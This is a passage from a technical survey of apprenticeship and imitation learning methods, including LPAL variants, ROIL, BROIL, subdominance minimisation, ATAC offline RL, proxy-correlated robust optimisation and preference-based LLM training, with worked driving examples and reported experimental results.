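| Policy | Lead on safety | Lead on speed | Largest absolute gap | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always erratic (the expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 balanced, 3/4 fast | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 |

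Lower values are better for both objectives, so the first favours the expert's own driving and the second favours the policy that beats the expert on both features.

Zahavy and colleagues go further in their paper on away steps, arguing that allowing weights of either sign loses no generality because multiplying a reward by a constant does not change which policy is best. This holds for positive constants, but a positive constant cannot turn a reward for speed into a penalty.

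The table shows how the choice of rewards cuts across the choice of rule for each player.

| Method | Adversary | Learner | Allowed rewards | Can v∗ be positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWAL, 2007 and average-reward versions | Multiplicative weights | Best response | Non-negative weights | Yes |
| GTAL | Worst feature for the current policy | Gradient steps | Non-negative weights | Yes, but the learner may miss it |
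| Projection, with or without away steps | Worst reward for the average policy | Best response | Weights of either sign | No |
| GAIL | Classifier | Gradient steps | Nearly any function | No |
| OAL, version with a proof | Gradual updates | Gradual updates | A cost for each state-action pair | No |

The techniques do not require imitation. The largest shortfall is a maximum of linear functions of the visit counts, so it is convex and fits the 2021 scheme as well as a distance does. A low-regret learner could explore an unknown environment while the adversary used multiplicative weights over features of known sign. The general theorem would then guarantee that the learner's average policy comes close to the full lead v∗, with an error that depends on both players' regrets and on the accuracy of the expert estimate.

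## Linear programs for large problems and imperfect demonstrations, from 2019 on

LPAL's solver finds the best policy for its objective, which gradient methods cannot guarantee, but its linear program is too large for most realistic tasks. From 2019 on, several papers tried to shrink the program. Others changed it to handle demonstrations that misrepresent which states the expert visits, or an expert who performs badly.

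### Why the program grows

LPAL has one unknown for every state-action pair and one flow constraint for every state, so adding a quantity with ten possible values to the state, such as the speed of another car, multiplies both numbers by ten. The dual program has fewer unknowns, one per state plus the k reward weights, but has an inequality for every state-action pair.

What has to shrink is the table of visit counts, the list of state values, or the list of constraints.

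### A penalty in place of the constraints

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2019, search only among tables of the form

x = c₁ξ₁ + c₂ξ₂ + … + c_dξ_d

Here the designer chooses ξ₁, …, ξ_d, which are fixed tables over the state-action pairs, and only the d coefficients are unknown. A problem with millions of states may have fifty coefficients.

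Such a table will rarely satisfy the flow constraints exactly, and some of its entries may be negative. It still defines a policy if one replaces the negative entries with zero and divides by each state's total as before. (In a state with no positive entry, the policy picks actions at random.) Let N(x) be the total size of the negative entries and F(x) the total amount by which x breaks the flow constraints. The policy's true visit counts then differ from x, summed over all pairs, by at most

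(2N(x) + F(x)) / (1−γ)

A table that nearly obeys the constraints therefore yields a policy that nearly has those visit counts. This allows the program to drop the constraints and charge for breaking them:

L(c) = Σᵢ |μᵢ(x) − μ_E(i)| + M · (N(x) + F(x))

The first sum is over the k features, μᵢ(x) is the expectation of feature i computed from x, and M is a large number. The absolute values appear because each reward weight can range from −1 to 1, so this learner imitates the expert. Kamoutsi and colleagues note that a similar analysis would work for the non-negative weights of the 2007 game.

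L is convex, so repeated small steps downhill approach its minimum. An exact step would add up the violations over all states and pairs. Instead, each step draws one state-action pair and one state at random, checks whether the pair's entry is negative and whether the state's flow balances, and divides each correction by the probability of drawing that pair or state. On average this gives the right direction. The update is

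c ← projection of (c − η · estimated gradient)

where the projection keeps the coefficients within a fixed distance of zero. The algorithm returns the policy for the average of all its coefficients.

Write D(π) for the total absolute gap between the features of a policy π and the expert's. With M = 1/ε, enough demonstrations and enough steps, the returned policy satisfies, with high probability and for every choice of c in the search space,

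D(returned policy) ≤ D(policy of c) + (C₁ + 1/ε) · (N(x) + F(x)) + C₂ε

C₁ and C₂ depend on the features, the tables and γ. So the learner does about as well as the best table in its search space, provided that some good table almost satisfies the constraints. If the best table's violations add up to 0.01 and ε is also 0.01, the middle term alone is at least 1.

The method still depends on the number of states, even though that number does not appear in the bound. Correcting the flow into a state requires the probability of reaching that state from every state-action pair that leads there. The gradient estimates are also very noisy if the sampling rarely draws pairs where the ξ tables have large entries. Because M grows as ε falls, the required number of steps grows like 1/ε⁴. The main text contains no experiments.

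### The saddle-point form of the 2007 game

In their paper on primal-dual learning, also of 2021, Kamoutsi and colleagues returned to non-negative weights that sum to 1. They merged LPAL and its dual into a single game without flow constraints. With rewards in place of the costs they use, it is

max over x, min over w and u, of Σ x(s, a) [w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ θ(s, a, s′)u(s′) − u(s)] + Σ α(s)u(s) − w·μ_E

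The adversary now chooses the state values u as well as the reward weights w. If x obeys the flow constraints, the terms in u cancel, leaving only the learner's lead over the expert. If x counts more visits to some state than there are arrivals, the adversary can lower the total by raising u for that state. So the learner has no reason to break the constraints, and the solution is the same as LPAL's.

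Both x and u are still as large as the state space, so both get the treatment described above. The learner's visit frequencies become a mixture of d candidate distributions, with probabilities p, and u becomes a weighted sum of a few basis functions. Each iteration then makes three cheap updates from simulated steps:

1. Pick a candidate distribution at random, draw a state-action pair from it and simulate the next state. Multiply that candidate's probability by a factor that is larger the better the step looks under the current w and u, and rescale p.
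2. Draw a starting state, and a simulated step from the current mixture. Shift the coefficients of u so as to penalise any imbalance between arrivals and visits.
3. Draw another pair from the mixture. Multiply each reward weight by e raised to −η times the pair's lead over the expert's average on that feature, and rescale w.

The third update applies MWAL's multiplicative-weights rule to a single sampled pair instead of a whole policy. In the driving example, suppose the weights are equal, η is 0.1 and the sampled pair is careful driving, which scores 0.8 higher than the erratic expert on safety and 0.6 lower on speed. The weight on safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.465. The algorithm never solves a planning problem, but it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action. This requires more than a recording of the expert but less than a table of transition probabilities.

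After enough iterations, the policy obtained from the average mixture satisfies, with probability 1−δ,

(1−γ) [V(π) − V(expert)] ≥ (1−γ)v∗ − ε − ε_approx

Unlike most successors to the 2007 game, this method keeps the full lead v∗ in its guarantee. It needs 8 ln(4k/δ)/ε² demonstrations and, when ε is small, on the order of β²d ln(1/δ)/((1−γ)ε)² iterations, where β ≥ 2 limits the size of u. Neither figure depends on the number of states. With k = 10 features, d = 100 candidates, β = 2, γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the method needs about 5,300 demonstrations and, ignoring constants, 12 million iterations.

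The main difficulty is the last term, ε_approx, which is at most 2/(1−γ) times the sum of two errors. The first is β times the distance from a maximin policy's visit frequencies to the nearest mixture of candidates. With the numbers above, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.4 per step, four times ε. The second is the error in representing the value function of the policy the algorithm returns, under the feature on which that policy does worst, and that value function is not known in advance. Another version of the theorem requires a good fit only to the value function of an optimal dual solution, but it puts a stronger condition on the basis.

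Kamoutsi and colleagues admit that good candidate distributions are hard to choose. They suggest using the visit distributions of heuristic policies, or of several mediocre experts that are easy to obtain, and letting the algorithm improve on them. For the values, they propose the optimal value function of each feature taken alone. They state that the required function is then always representable, but this is not true in general. In the driving example, the best policy earns 9 when only safety counts and 9 when only speed counts, but 6 when they count equally, so the optimal value for an average of rewards is not the average of the optimal values. With one state, a single coefficient can correct the difference, but with many states the difference may vary from state to state. Their experiments are preliminary and use one small problem, so nobody has yet shown that the method performs as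 well on a large problem as the bound suggests.

### Sampling the constraints

A robot arm has infinitely many states and actions, so its dual program has infinitely many inequalities, one for each state-action pair. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) represents the cost and the value function with a few basis functions each and keeps only a random finite subset of the inequalities. When a program has few unknowns, a solution that satisfies many randomly drawn constraints is likely to satisfy nearly all the others.

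Their program finds the cost that explains the expert with the least slack ε, where the expert's measured shortfall may be at most ε and no inequality may fail by more than ε. They prove that a slack of ε means exactly that the expert is within (2−γ)/(1−γ) · ε of optimal for the cost found, which is 11ε when γ is 0.9. An extra equation rules out constant costs, which would otherwise fit any expert perfectly. If every inequality is enforced, the slack is at most a constant times the error of the two sets of basis functions.

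This method returns only a cost function, so a policy must be computed separately. It also assumes that the expert is optimal, so it does not address imperfect experts, the case for which the 2007 game was designed.

### Proximal point imitation learning

*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) avoids the choice of candidate distributions. It assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which each feature has its own distribution over next states, and the features of a state-action pair are the probabilities of drawing the next state from each distribution. The expected future value of any action is then a weighted sum of the features, as the reward is, so the value of every action can be written as Q(s, a) = q·φ(s, a), where q is a short list of coefficients.

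They also replace gradient steps with proximal steps. A gradient step follows the slope at the current point, while a proximal step goes to the point that maximises the objective minus a penalty for moving away. The difference matters because the worst-case lead has a kink wherever the worst feature changes. In the driving example, if p is the share of balanced driving and the rest is fast driving, the worst-case lead is the smaller of 0.5p and 0.2 − 0.3p. Starting from p = 0.2, gradient steps of size 0.2 go to 0.3, 0.24, 0.34, 0.28 and so on, without ever settling. One proximal step of the same size, with squared distance as the penalty, reaches 0.25, and further steps stay there.

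For the imitation problem the charge is a relative entropy, and the policy update takes a familiar form:

πₖ(a|s) ∝ πₖ₋₁(a|s) · exp(ηQ(s, a))

The new part is how the algorithm finds Q. Methods such as OAL update the reward first and evaluate the policy under it afterwards. Here the reward weights w and the coefficients q jointly minimise a single smooth convex function. In terms of rewards, and with one step size η throughout, it is

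G(w, q) = (1/η) ln Σ dᵢ exp(ηδᵢ) + (1−γ) [Σ α(s)V(s) − w·μ_E]

where V(s) = (1/η) ln Σ πₖ₋₁(a|s) exp(ηQ(s, a)) is a softened maximum of Q over actions, dᵢ is the average of feature i under the previous policy, and

δᵢ = wᵢ + γ · (expected V after feature i) − qᵢ

The expression in square brackets is the objective of LPAL's dual program. The first term replaces the dual's constraints, because δᵢ is positive when q is less than the reward plus the future value. So each iteration solves a smoothed version of the 2008 dual with only two numbers per feature.

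If the minimisation is exact, the most by which the learner can fall short of the expert shrinks as 1/K after K iterations, apart from the error in the demonstrations, compared with 1/√K for MWAL. With sampled transitions, the full method needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ of them to reduce the shortfall to ε, so halving ε takes 32 times as much data. The proof also requires every policy along the way to explore all directions of the feature space. As stated, the theorem limits how far the learner can fall behind the expert, but does not guarantee that the learner outperforms the expert when v∗ is positive.

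Viano and colleagues tested the method much more widely than earlier methods had been tested. In several small problems with finitely many states, it beat GAIL, a related adversarial method called AIRL, and IQ-Learn, which learns action values without a separate reward. With neural networks on Cartpole and Acrobot, it did well but not as well as IQ-Learn. On the Atari game Pong, a version that learns from recordings alone reached the expert's level after 200,000 recorded state-action pairs. The method also matched the expert on the simulated Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker tasks. In those tasks the policy update has no closed form, so they approximated it with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The theory does not cover the neural networks or this approximation.

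The recovered reward can be useful when the environment changes. In one experiment, the researchers trained the learner on a grid, then swapped the effects of the actions so that "down" moved the agent left and "up" moved it right. The expert's policy and the learner's copy of it both failed in the new grid, but a new policy planned for the recovered reward was optimal. The researchers warn that this will not always work, since many rewards explain the same behaviour in one environment but lead to different behaviour in another.

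### Demonstrations from the wrong states

All these programs compare the learner with μ_E, which they estimate by counting how often the expert took each action. Doko and colleagues point out that the counts can be wrong even if every demonstrated action is right. The expert may have started from different places than the learner will, or a teacher may dwell on the hard parts of a task. The data may also be answers to separate questions ("what would you do here?") rather than trajectories.

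Their counterexample has two states. In state 1, action a₁ almost always stays there, with a small chance of slipping into state 2, while a₂ goes to state 2 at once. State 2 has one action and no way out. The expert always chooses a₁. The learner receives one demonstration for each state, so it has seen the right action everywhere. The formula that Doko and colleagues print for the expert's visits does not match their diagram, so the table uses values recomputed from the diagram, with γ at 0.99 and a slip probability of 1 in 10,000. (The agent starts in state 2 with the same small probability.)

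| Expected discounted visits | State 1, a₁ | State 1, a₂ | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Estimate from the two demonstrations | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| LPAL's policy | 50.0 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

The estimate gives the two states equal time because each appears once in the data. With one feature per state-action pair, LPAL finds the visit counts closest to that estimate. The expert's policy differs from it by 49 visits. A policy that takes a₂ about 1% of the time in state 1 differs by only 0.5, so LPAL ranks it above the expert's policy, although a₂ never appears in the demonstrations. If the reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the expert earns 99 and the learner about 50. GAIL's distance measure leads to a similar mixture.

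Doko and colleagues let the weights have either sign and call the difference from the original LPAL superficial. In this example, non-negative weights do give almost the same policy. No policy has the visit counts (50, 0, 50), so the value of the game against those counts is slightly negative. The proof that v∗ is never negative doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the expert's figures come from a real policy.

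The example is consistent with LPAL's guarantee, which weakens by twice the error in the expert's feature expectations. Here that error is 49 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. But more data of the same kind would not reduce the error, and copying the demonstrated actions would have solved the problem.

### ROIL: regret against every consistent expert

Their remedy, Robust Offline Imitation Learning (ROIL), uses the demonstrations only as evidence of what the expert does in a given state. Any policy that takes the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state could be the expert's, whatever it does elsewhere. From these policies, ROIL chooses the one with the smallest worst-case regret over all combinations of a consistent expert policy and an allowed reward.

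This involves maximising over the reward and the expert's policy together. Because the two unknowns are multiplied, the problem is hard in general, but it becomes a linear program in three steps.

First, a policy is consistent with the data exactly when its visit counts are zero for every undemonstrated action in a demonstrated state. This condition is linear, so it can be added to the flow constraints. Second, for a fixed reward, the worst expert is the best consistent policy for that reward, which a planner can find. Third, the resulting regret is a convex function of the reward weights, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of allowed weights. When the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the corners are the 2k rewards that consist of a single feature or its negative.

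Let Uᵢ and Lᵢ be the largest and smallest expectations of feature i that any consistent policy attains. After solving 2k planning problems to find them, ROIL solves one program:

minimise t, subject to

- t ≥ Uᵢ − μᵢ(x) and t ≥ μᵢ(x) − Lᵢ for each feature i
- x satisfies the flow constraints
- x(s, a) = 0 for every undemonstrated action a in a demonstrated state s

ROIL chooses a policy as close as possible to the center of the set of policies the expert might have been following. If the demonstrations cover every state, only one policy is consistent with them, and ROIL returns it, which solves the two-state counterexample.

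ROIL can do worse than LPAL when it ignores how often states appear in the data. In another example by Doko and colleagues, the agent starts in state 1 and moves to either state 2, where it gets a reward of 1 at every step, or state 3, where it gets −1. It then stays there forever. The expert chooses state 2, but the data contain only many visits to state 2 and no demonstration in state 1. ROIL therefore chooses at random, and with γ at 0.9 its average return is 0, compared with the expert's 9. LPAL would choose state 2 because it appears so often in the data. When the frequencies are trustworthy, ROIL can use them too, by discarding consistent experts whose feature expectations are far from the estimate. Its regret bound is then essentially the same as LPAL's.

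The comparison used a 40 by 40 grid whose coloured squares were the features, with up to 10,000 state-action pairs demonstrated by an optimal expert. In one test, the data came from the expert's own trajectories, and LPAL performed very well and improved with more data. In the other, a random walk chose the states and the expert only supplied the action for each. More data did not reliably help LPAL or GAIL in this second test, while ROIL worked well in both. With few demonstrations ROIL was too conservative, but a variant that discards rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour performs poorly did much better.

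ROIL cannot improve on an expert whose actions it has seen in every state. The driving example has only one state, so a single demonstration of erratic driving makes the learner always drive erratically. The same construction could avoid this if the weights were non-negative and the learner's own actions were unrestricted. The program could then maximise the smallest of μᵢ(x) − Uᵢ, which would guarantee a lead over every consistent expert. For the erratic driver, that lead is again 1.25. Where the data leave many states uncovered, each Uᵢ would be high and the guaranteed lead might well be negative.

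### A prior guess of the reward

Junca and Leiva deal with a bad expert by asking the designer for a rough guess at the reward. They start from LPAL's dual program, which finds the reward that makes the expert look best, and add one term. The program chooses a reward r to minimise

(expert's shortfall from optimal under r) + κ Σ (r(s, a) − r̂(s, a))²

where r̂ is the guess and κ (α in their notation) sets how much it counts. The reward is a separate number between −1 and 1 for each state-action pair, so the designer need not list any features. If κ is 0 and r must be a weighted average of given features, the program is LPAL's dual. As κ grows, r approaches r̂ and the learner ends up planning for the guess.

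In the corresponding game, the adversary may pick any reward in the allowed range but pays for its distance from the guess. With x and x_E now standing for average visits per step, the learner solves

max over x, min over r, of Σ (x − x_E) r + κ Σ (r − r̂)²

As long as r stays within its limits, the adversary's best choice is r = r̂ − (x − x_E)/(2κ). Substituting it leaves the learner to maximise

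Σ (x − x_E) r̂ − (1/4κ) Σ (x − x_E)²

This is the learner's advantage over the expert under the guessed reward, minus a penalty for behaving differently from the expert. Suppose the designer of the driving task guesses that safety and speed matter equally, so that balanced driving has a reward of 0.6 per step and erratic driving 0.4. With κ = 1, the learner drives erratically 80% of the time and in a balanced way 20% of the time. When κ is 5 or more, it always drives in a balanced way.

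The game also yields a guarantee. Since the adversary could have picked the true reward, the learner's lead under it is at least

P − κ Σ (r_true − r̂)²

where P is the program's optimal value, which is never negative. An accurate guess therefore ensures that the learner does no worse than the expert, and a poor guess can cost it up to κ times the squared error. The 2007 game asks for less, only the features and their signs, and its guarantee does not depend on anyone's estimate of the weights.

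Junca and Leiva prove that the learner's policy is optimal for the reward the program finds. They solve the game with random updates similar to those of the 2021 algorithm. The number of iterations is on the order of the larger of κ²|S|³|A|²/ε² and |S||A| ln(|S||A|)/ε². For 100 states, 4 actions, and κ = ε = 0.1, these are 16 million and about 240,000. Giving every state-action pair its own reward brings back the dependence on the number of states that earlier methods were designed to remove.

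Their main test is a shop that stocks up to 15 units of one product, with demand of about 10 per period. Each unit costs 3 to order and 0.5 to hold, and sells for 15. The best policy always restocks to 14. The expert acts as though ordering costs 5 and holding costs 8, and so keeps too little stock. The prior guess is 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for the price. With κ at 0.1, the learned policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. The inferred reward was less accurate. Its holding cost was 2.3, further from the truth than the prior guess, probably because the expert's behaviour raised it.

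In a second test the guess was exactly right, and the learner beat the same expert at every κ tried between 0 and 0.5. The improvement at small κ is hard to credit to the method, because the exact solution copies the expert's visits as κ approaches 0. Any improvement there must come from errors in the approximate algorithm.

They also used an optimal expert and κ = 0 to compare their version with one that searches only over weighted averages of the three true cost components. The three-component version settled on its weights faster, and its policies were about as good in small shops but worse in larger ones. Both exact solutions would be optimal here, so this difference also comes from the algorithm rather than from the two sets of rewards.

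On a grid with obstacles and goals, the guess contained a random half of each. A moderate κ made the obstacles stand out more clearly in the inferred reward, while the policy hardly changed. With too large a κ, the program failed to identify obstacles missing from the guess. Junca and Leiva have no rule for choosing κ and list this as an open problem, along with scaling up the method and constructing a sensible guess for a complex task.

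## Later ways to improve on the expert under an uncertain reward, from 2020 on

In the 2007 game, the learner can guarantee doing better than a poor expert because the known signs of the features rule out many possible rewards. Since 2020, several groups have narrowed down the rewards by other means, such as a probability distribution, recorded rewards or people's comparisons. One group kept using the known signs but set a higher standard than the expert's average.

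### A risk measure in place of the worst reward

Brown and colleagues replace the single worst reward with a probability distribution over rewards. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), chooses the policy that maximises

λ · E[ψ] + (1−λ) · CVaR_α[ψ]

Here ψ is the policy's performance under a reward drawn from the distribution, measured as either the policy's value or its value minus the expert's, depending on the version. CVaR_α, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst 1−α share of draws.

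Only the average over all rewards counts when λ = 1, and only the bad draws count when λ = 0, with α determining how many. If the distribution consists of 2,000 sampled rewards, α = 0.95 averages over the worst 100, and α = 0.9995 leaves only the worst one. LPAL is the special case of the version with an expert in which λ = 0, each of the k single-feature rewards has equal probability, and α is at least 1 − 1/k, so that the tail contains only the worst feature.

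BROIL is also a linear program over visit counts, with one extra unknown for each sampled reward. Solving it on a 60 by 60 grid took about two minutes on a laptop.

In the four-style driving example with all splits of the weight equally likely, the maximin policy's lead is always 1.25, so its CVaR is also 1.25. Balanced driving has a higher average lead of 2, but its CVaR at α = 0.95 is −0.85. BROIL returns the maximin policy when λ is below about 0.74 and balanced driving when λ is above that.

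Measuring performance relative to an expert also changes which behavior counts as cautious. Brown and colleagues tested both versions on their grid of white and red cells, where the single demonstration had avoided red. With λ = 0, the version relative to the expert avoided red completely. The other version took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might be penalized too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. Both did better than one form of LPAL, the one that does not assume the signs of the reward weights are known.

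### When the distribution comes from a bad expert

In the grid experiment, the distribution over rewards that BROIL needs came from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This method assumes that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's value under the true reward. Rewards that give the demonstrated actions higher values than the alternatives therefore become more likely. A larger β makes the assumed expert more likely to choose the best action.

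This is a problem if the expert is bad. Suppose the learner watches the erratic driver for a long time, with β = 10 as in the experiments. If the weights can have either sign and have Euclidean length 1, the distribution concentrates near weights of −0.82 on safety and −0.57 on speed. Erratic driving is the best style under that reward, so BROIL copies it at every setting of λ and α. The risk measure doesn't help because hardly any uncertainty is left.

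Adding the 2007 assumption that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1 helps. The distribution then concentrates near 0.2 on safety and 0.8 on speed, and the learner always drives fast. It never does worse than the erratic driver, but it does no better if only safety matters, whereas the maximin policy would still do better by 1.25.

The distribution can also come from other evidence. Javed and colleagues infer it from preferences between demonstrated trajectories. They also extend BROIL to larger problems by replacing the linear program with policy gradients. In a test without demonstrations, Brown and colleagues assumed a distribution over the costs of running and repairing a machine. The average-case policy never replaced parts, while the most cautious policy always replaced them in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two states before it.

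### Beating each demonstration by a margin

The 2007 game compares the learner with the average of the demonstrations, so bad demonstrations lower the standard. Suppose one of two demonstrations is balanced driving, which scores 0.6 on both safety and speed, and the other is sluggish driving, which scores 0.1 on safety and 0.5 on speed. The average is (0.35, 0.55). The maximin policy mixes 3/4 balanced and 1/4 fast driving, which scores (0.475, 0.675) and beats the average by 0.125 on each feature. But this policy is less safe than the balanced demonstration. Always driving in the balanced style would match or beat both demonstrations on each feature.

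Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, try to train a learner that beats every demonstration on every feature. Their features are costs, and like Syed and Schapire, they assume that no weight is negative. A learner that succeeds does better than every demonstrator under any allowed weights, even if the demonstrators each had different weights in mind.

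Usually no policy beats all the demonstrations, so they minimise how far the learner is from doing so. For one demonstration, this distance, the subdominance, is

Σ max(0, αₖ(fₖ(learner) − fₖ(demonstration)) + 1)

where the sum runs over the features, fₖ is the total cost on feature k, and αₖ is a positive number that the method learns. The term for a feature reaches zero once the learner's cost is lower by 1/αₖ. A bad demonstration is easy to beat by that much, after which it has no further influence.

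Without the margin of 1, the subdominance equals the learner's worst shortfall against an adversary who can set each weight between 0 and αₖ. This adversary is stronger than the one in 2007 because it can give several features their maximum weight at once and choose new weights for each demonstration.

Syed and Schapire guarantee that the learner will do at least as well as the average demonstration, whatever the demonstrations are like. Ziebart and colleagues instead give a lower bound on the share of new demonstrations that the learner will beat on every cost. If the learner fails to clear the margin on 40 of 200 training demonstrations, that share is at least 80% on average, provided the new demonstrations come from the same source. The bound can be zero if the demonstrations involve conflicting trade-offs.

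The experiment used recordings of 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target, 300 times each. The costs were squared position, speed and acceleration in two directions. The learned movements beat 78% of the test demonstrations on every cost. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that best explains all the demonstrations, beat 50%. Removing slow demonstrations from its training data raised this to 72%.

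*Superhuman Fairness* (2023) applies the idea to automated decisions about people, aiming to beat human decisions on several measures of accuracy and fairness at once.

### Subdominance on simulated robots

The 2022 method needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for given cost weights. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement with MinSubFI, which uses the subdominance directly as the training signal for a neural network policy. Most of their tests used 100 demonstrations from a mediocre policy, and one used recordings of human players.

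The table gives average true scores. T-REX infers a reward from ranked demonstrations, and the version shown uses the same cost features as MinSubFI. The learned-features version of MinSubFI derives its costs from labels that mark demonstrations as acceptable or not.

| Task | Demonstrations | MinSubFI | MinSubFI, learned features | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 198 | 200 | 200 | 199 |
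| Lunar Lander | 113 | 268 | −269 | 256 | 195 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,470 | 1,373 | 601 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,591 | 1,463 | 1,595 | 1,535 |
| Walker | 891 | 1,688 | 2,592 | 489 | 90 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | 193 | −487 | −254 | −310 |

MinSubFI with given features beat the average demonstration in all six cases, though only narrowly when the demonstrators were human players. Its success depended on the details of training, since the other four variants that Shah and colleagues tried scored far below the human players. A variant trained only on recorded data also fell short on Hopper.

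A method could beat the demonstrations on the listed costs without doing the task well. On Hopper, GAIL beat demonstrations on every cost about four times as often as MinSubFI did, yet its true score was below the demonstrators' average. On Lunar Lander with the mediocre policy's demonstrations, the learned-features version did this most often of any method but had one of the worst scores. The true score presumably depends on things the costs leave out, such as crashing.

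### Improving on the policy that produced the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour. Unlike demonstrations in apprenticeship learning, the record includes the reward received at each step. The remaining uncertainty is about how well a new policy would do when it takes actions that are rare or absent in the record.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a game. Their algorithm, ATAC, has an adversary called the critic, which chooses a function f that estimates the long-run value of each action. The policy's estimated lead over the behaviour policy, which produced the data, is

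L(π, f) = average over the data of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)]

where a is the recorded action and f(s, π) is the average value of the actions that π would take in the same state. The critic picks the f that minimises L(π, f) + βE(π, f), where E measures how badly f contradicts the recorded rewards and transitions. The policy then tries to maximise L against that critic.

The proof that the learner does no worse than the behaviour policy has two steps. First, the critic can choose the true value function of π, which has E = 0 and makes L equal to (1−γ) times the true lead. The critic's actual choice can only make L smaller, so L is never more than (1−γ) times the true lead. Second, L is zero when π is the behaviour policy, so the maximum of L over the learner's policies is at least zero. The result holds for every β ≥ 0 if the data are unlimited, the critic can represent the value function of every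 policy, and the learner can represent the behaviour policy.

With β = 0, the rewards do not affect the critic, and ATAC becomes an imitation method. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strictly improving on the behaviour policy requires recorded rewards, which is true when the critic can be almost any function. Syed and Schapire's learner can improve without recorded rewards because known signs restrict the adversary instead.

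The two kinds of knowledge help in different situations. If the record contains only erratic driving, its rewards give no direct information about the other three styles, and a flexible critic can assign them very low values. ATAC then copies the erratic driver. The 2007 learner can improve on that driver because it is given the transitions and the features of every style. But if the record contains all four styles, ATAC can find the best one for the actual reward without being given any features.

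### How ATAC performed

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on 24 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark of simulated robots. They also ran a version that maximises the policy's worst-case value instead of its worst-case lead. The table shows some median scores over 10 runs.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC | Worst-case value version | Copying the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed training data | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 | 11.8 |
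| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 35.8 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.9 |
| Pen, expert | 105.7 | 136.2 | 97.7 | 85.1 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 34.4 |
| Relocate, human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

ATAC's final policy beat the behaviour policy on 14 of the 24 datasets and fell slightly short on two. The other eight came from human demonstrations, or partly from policies that imitated them, and on those it did much worse. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the humans' actions depended on more than the current state, so no policy available to the learner could reproduce them. If so, the second step of the proof fails. None of the other algorithms they compared beat the behaviour policy on these eight datasets.

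They chose β separately for each dataset by running the trained policies in the simulator, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic for purely offline use. They argue that this tuning can be safe in practice because a user can start with β = 0, raise it gradually and stop when performance drops. On one Hopper dataset, ATAC outperformed the behaviour policy for all values of β between 0.01 and 10.

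*Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts the same game for policies whose actions are solutions to optimisation problems.

### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

Often a designer has a proxy, a reward that only approximates the true one, and a reference policy that behaves acceptably. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* assumes that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy on the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. The learner maximises its value under the worst reward with that correlation. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the learner's lead over it per step is at least

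rP − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the learner's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much its visits differ from those of the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy in the driving example uses all four styles equally and the proxy is speed. Always driving fast gives the highest proxy reward, but it guarantees an improvement only if r is above about 0.77. The learner can do better by changing each style's probability in proportion to its proxy reward. Using the balanced style 26% of the time, the fast style 42% and the erratic style 32% makes χ² equal to P², so the second term vanishes. The lead is then 0.62r for any true reward with correlation r.

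If the assumed correlation has the wrong sign, the same policy performs worse than the reference policy instead of better. At a true correlation of −0.3, it falls 0.19 standard deviations behind. The method also depends on variety in the reference policy's behaviour. The correlation places no limit on rewards for actions that the reference policy never takes, so the adversary can make those rewards arbitrarily low.

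In five test environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier approach that relies on a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy.

### Language models and the worst plausible reward

Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences between pairs of responses. They fit a reward model to the preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, keeps a whole set of reward models that fit the data almost equally well, and plays the game

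max over π, min over r in the set, of V(π, r) − V(π_ref, r)

This is the 2007 objective with a reference policy in place of the expert. In the theoretical version, the reward is again a weighted sum of known features, but the weights may have either sign, so the learner uses preferences to get the information that the known signs provided in 2007. In the driving example, fast and erratic driving are equally safe and differ only in speed. If people reliably prefer fast driving, every reward left in the set has a positive weight on speed. The learner is then guaranteed to gain by switching from erratic to fast driving, even if it knows nothing about the weight on safety.

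In each round of training, the algorithm looks for a policy whose responses would reveal the most about the reward, compares one of that policy's responses with one from the reference policy, and adds the resulting preference to the data. It then solves the game, and the solution becomes the reference policy for the next round. Staying with the reference policy always gives a lead of zero, so no round makes the model worse as long as the true reward is in the set.

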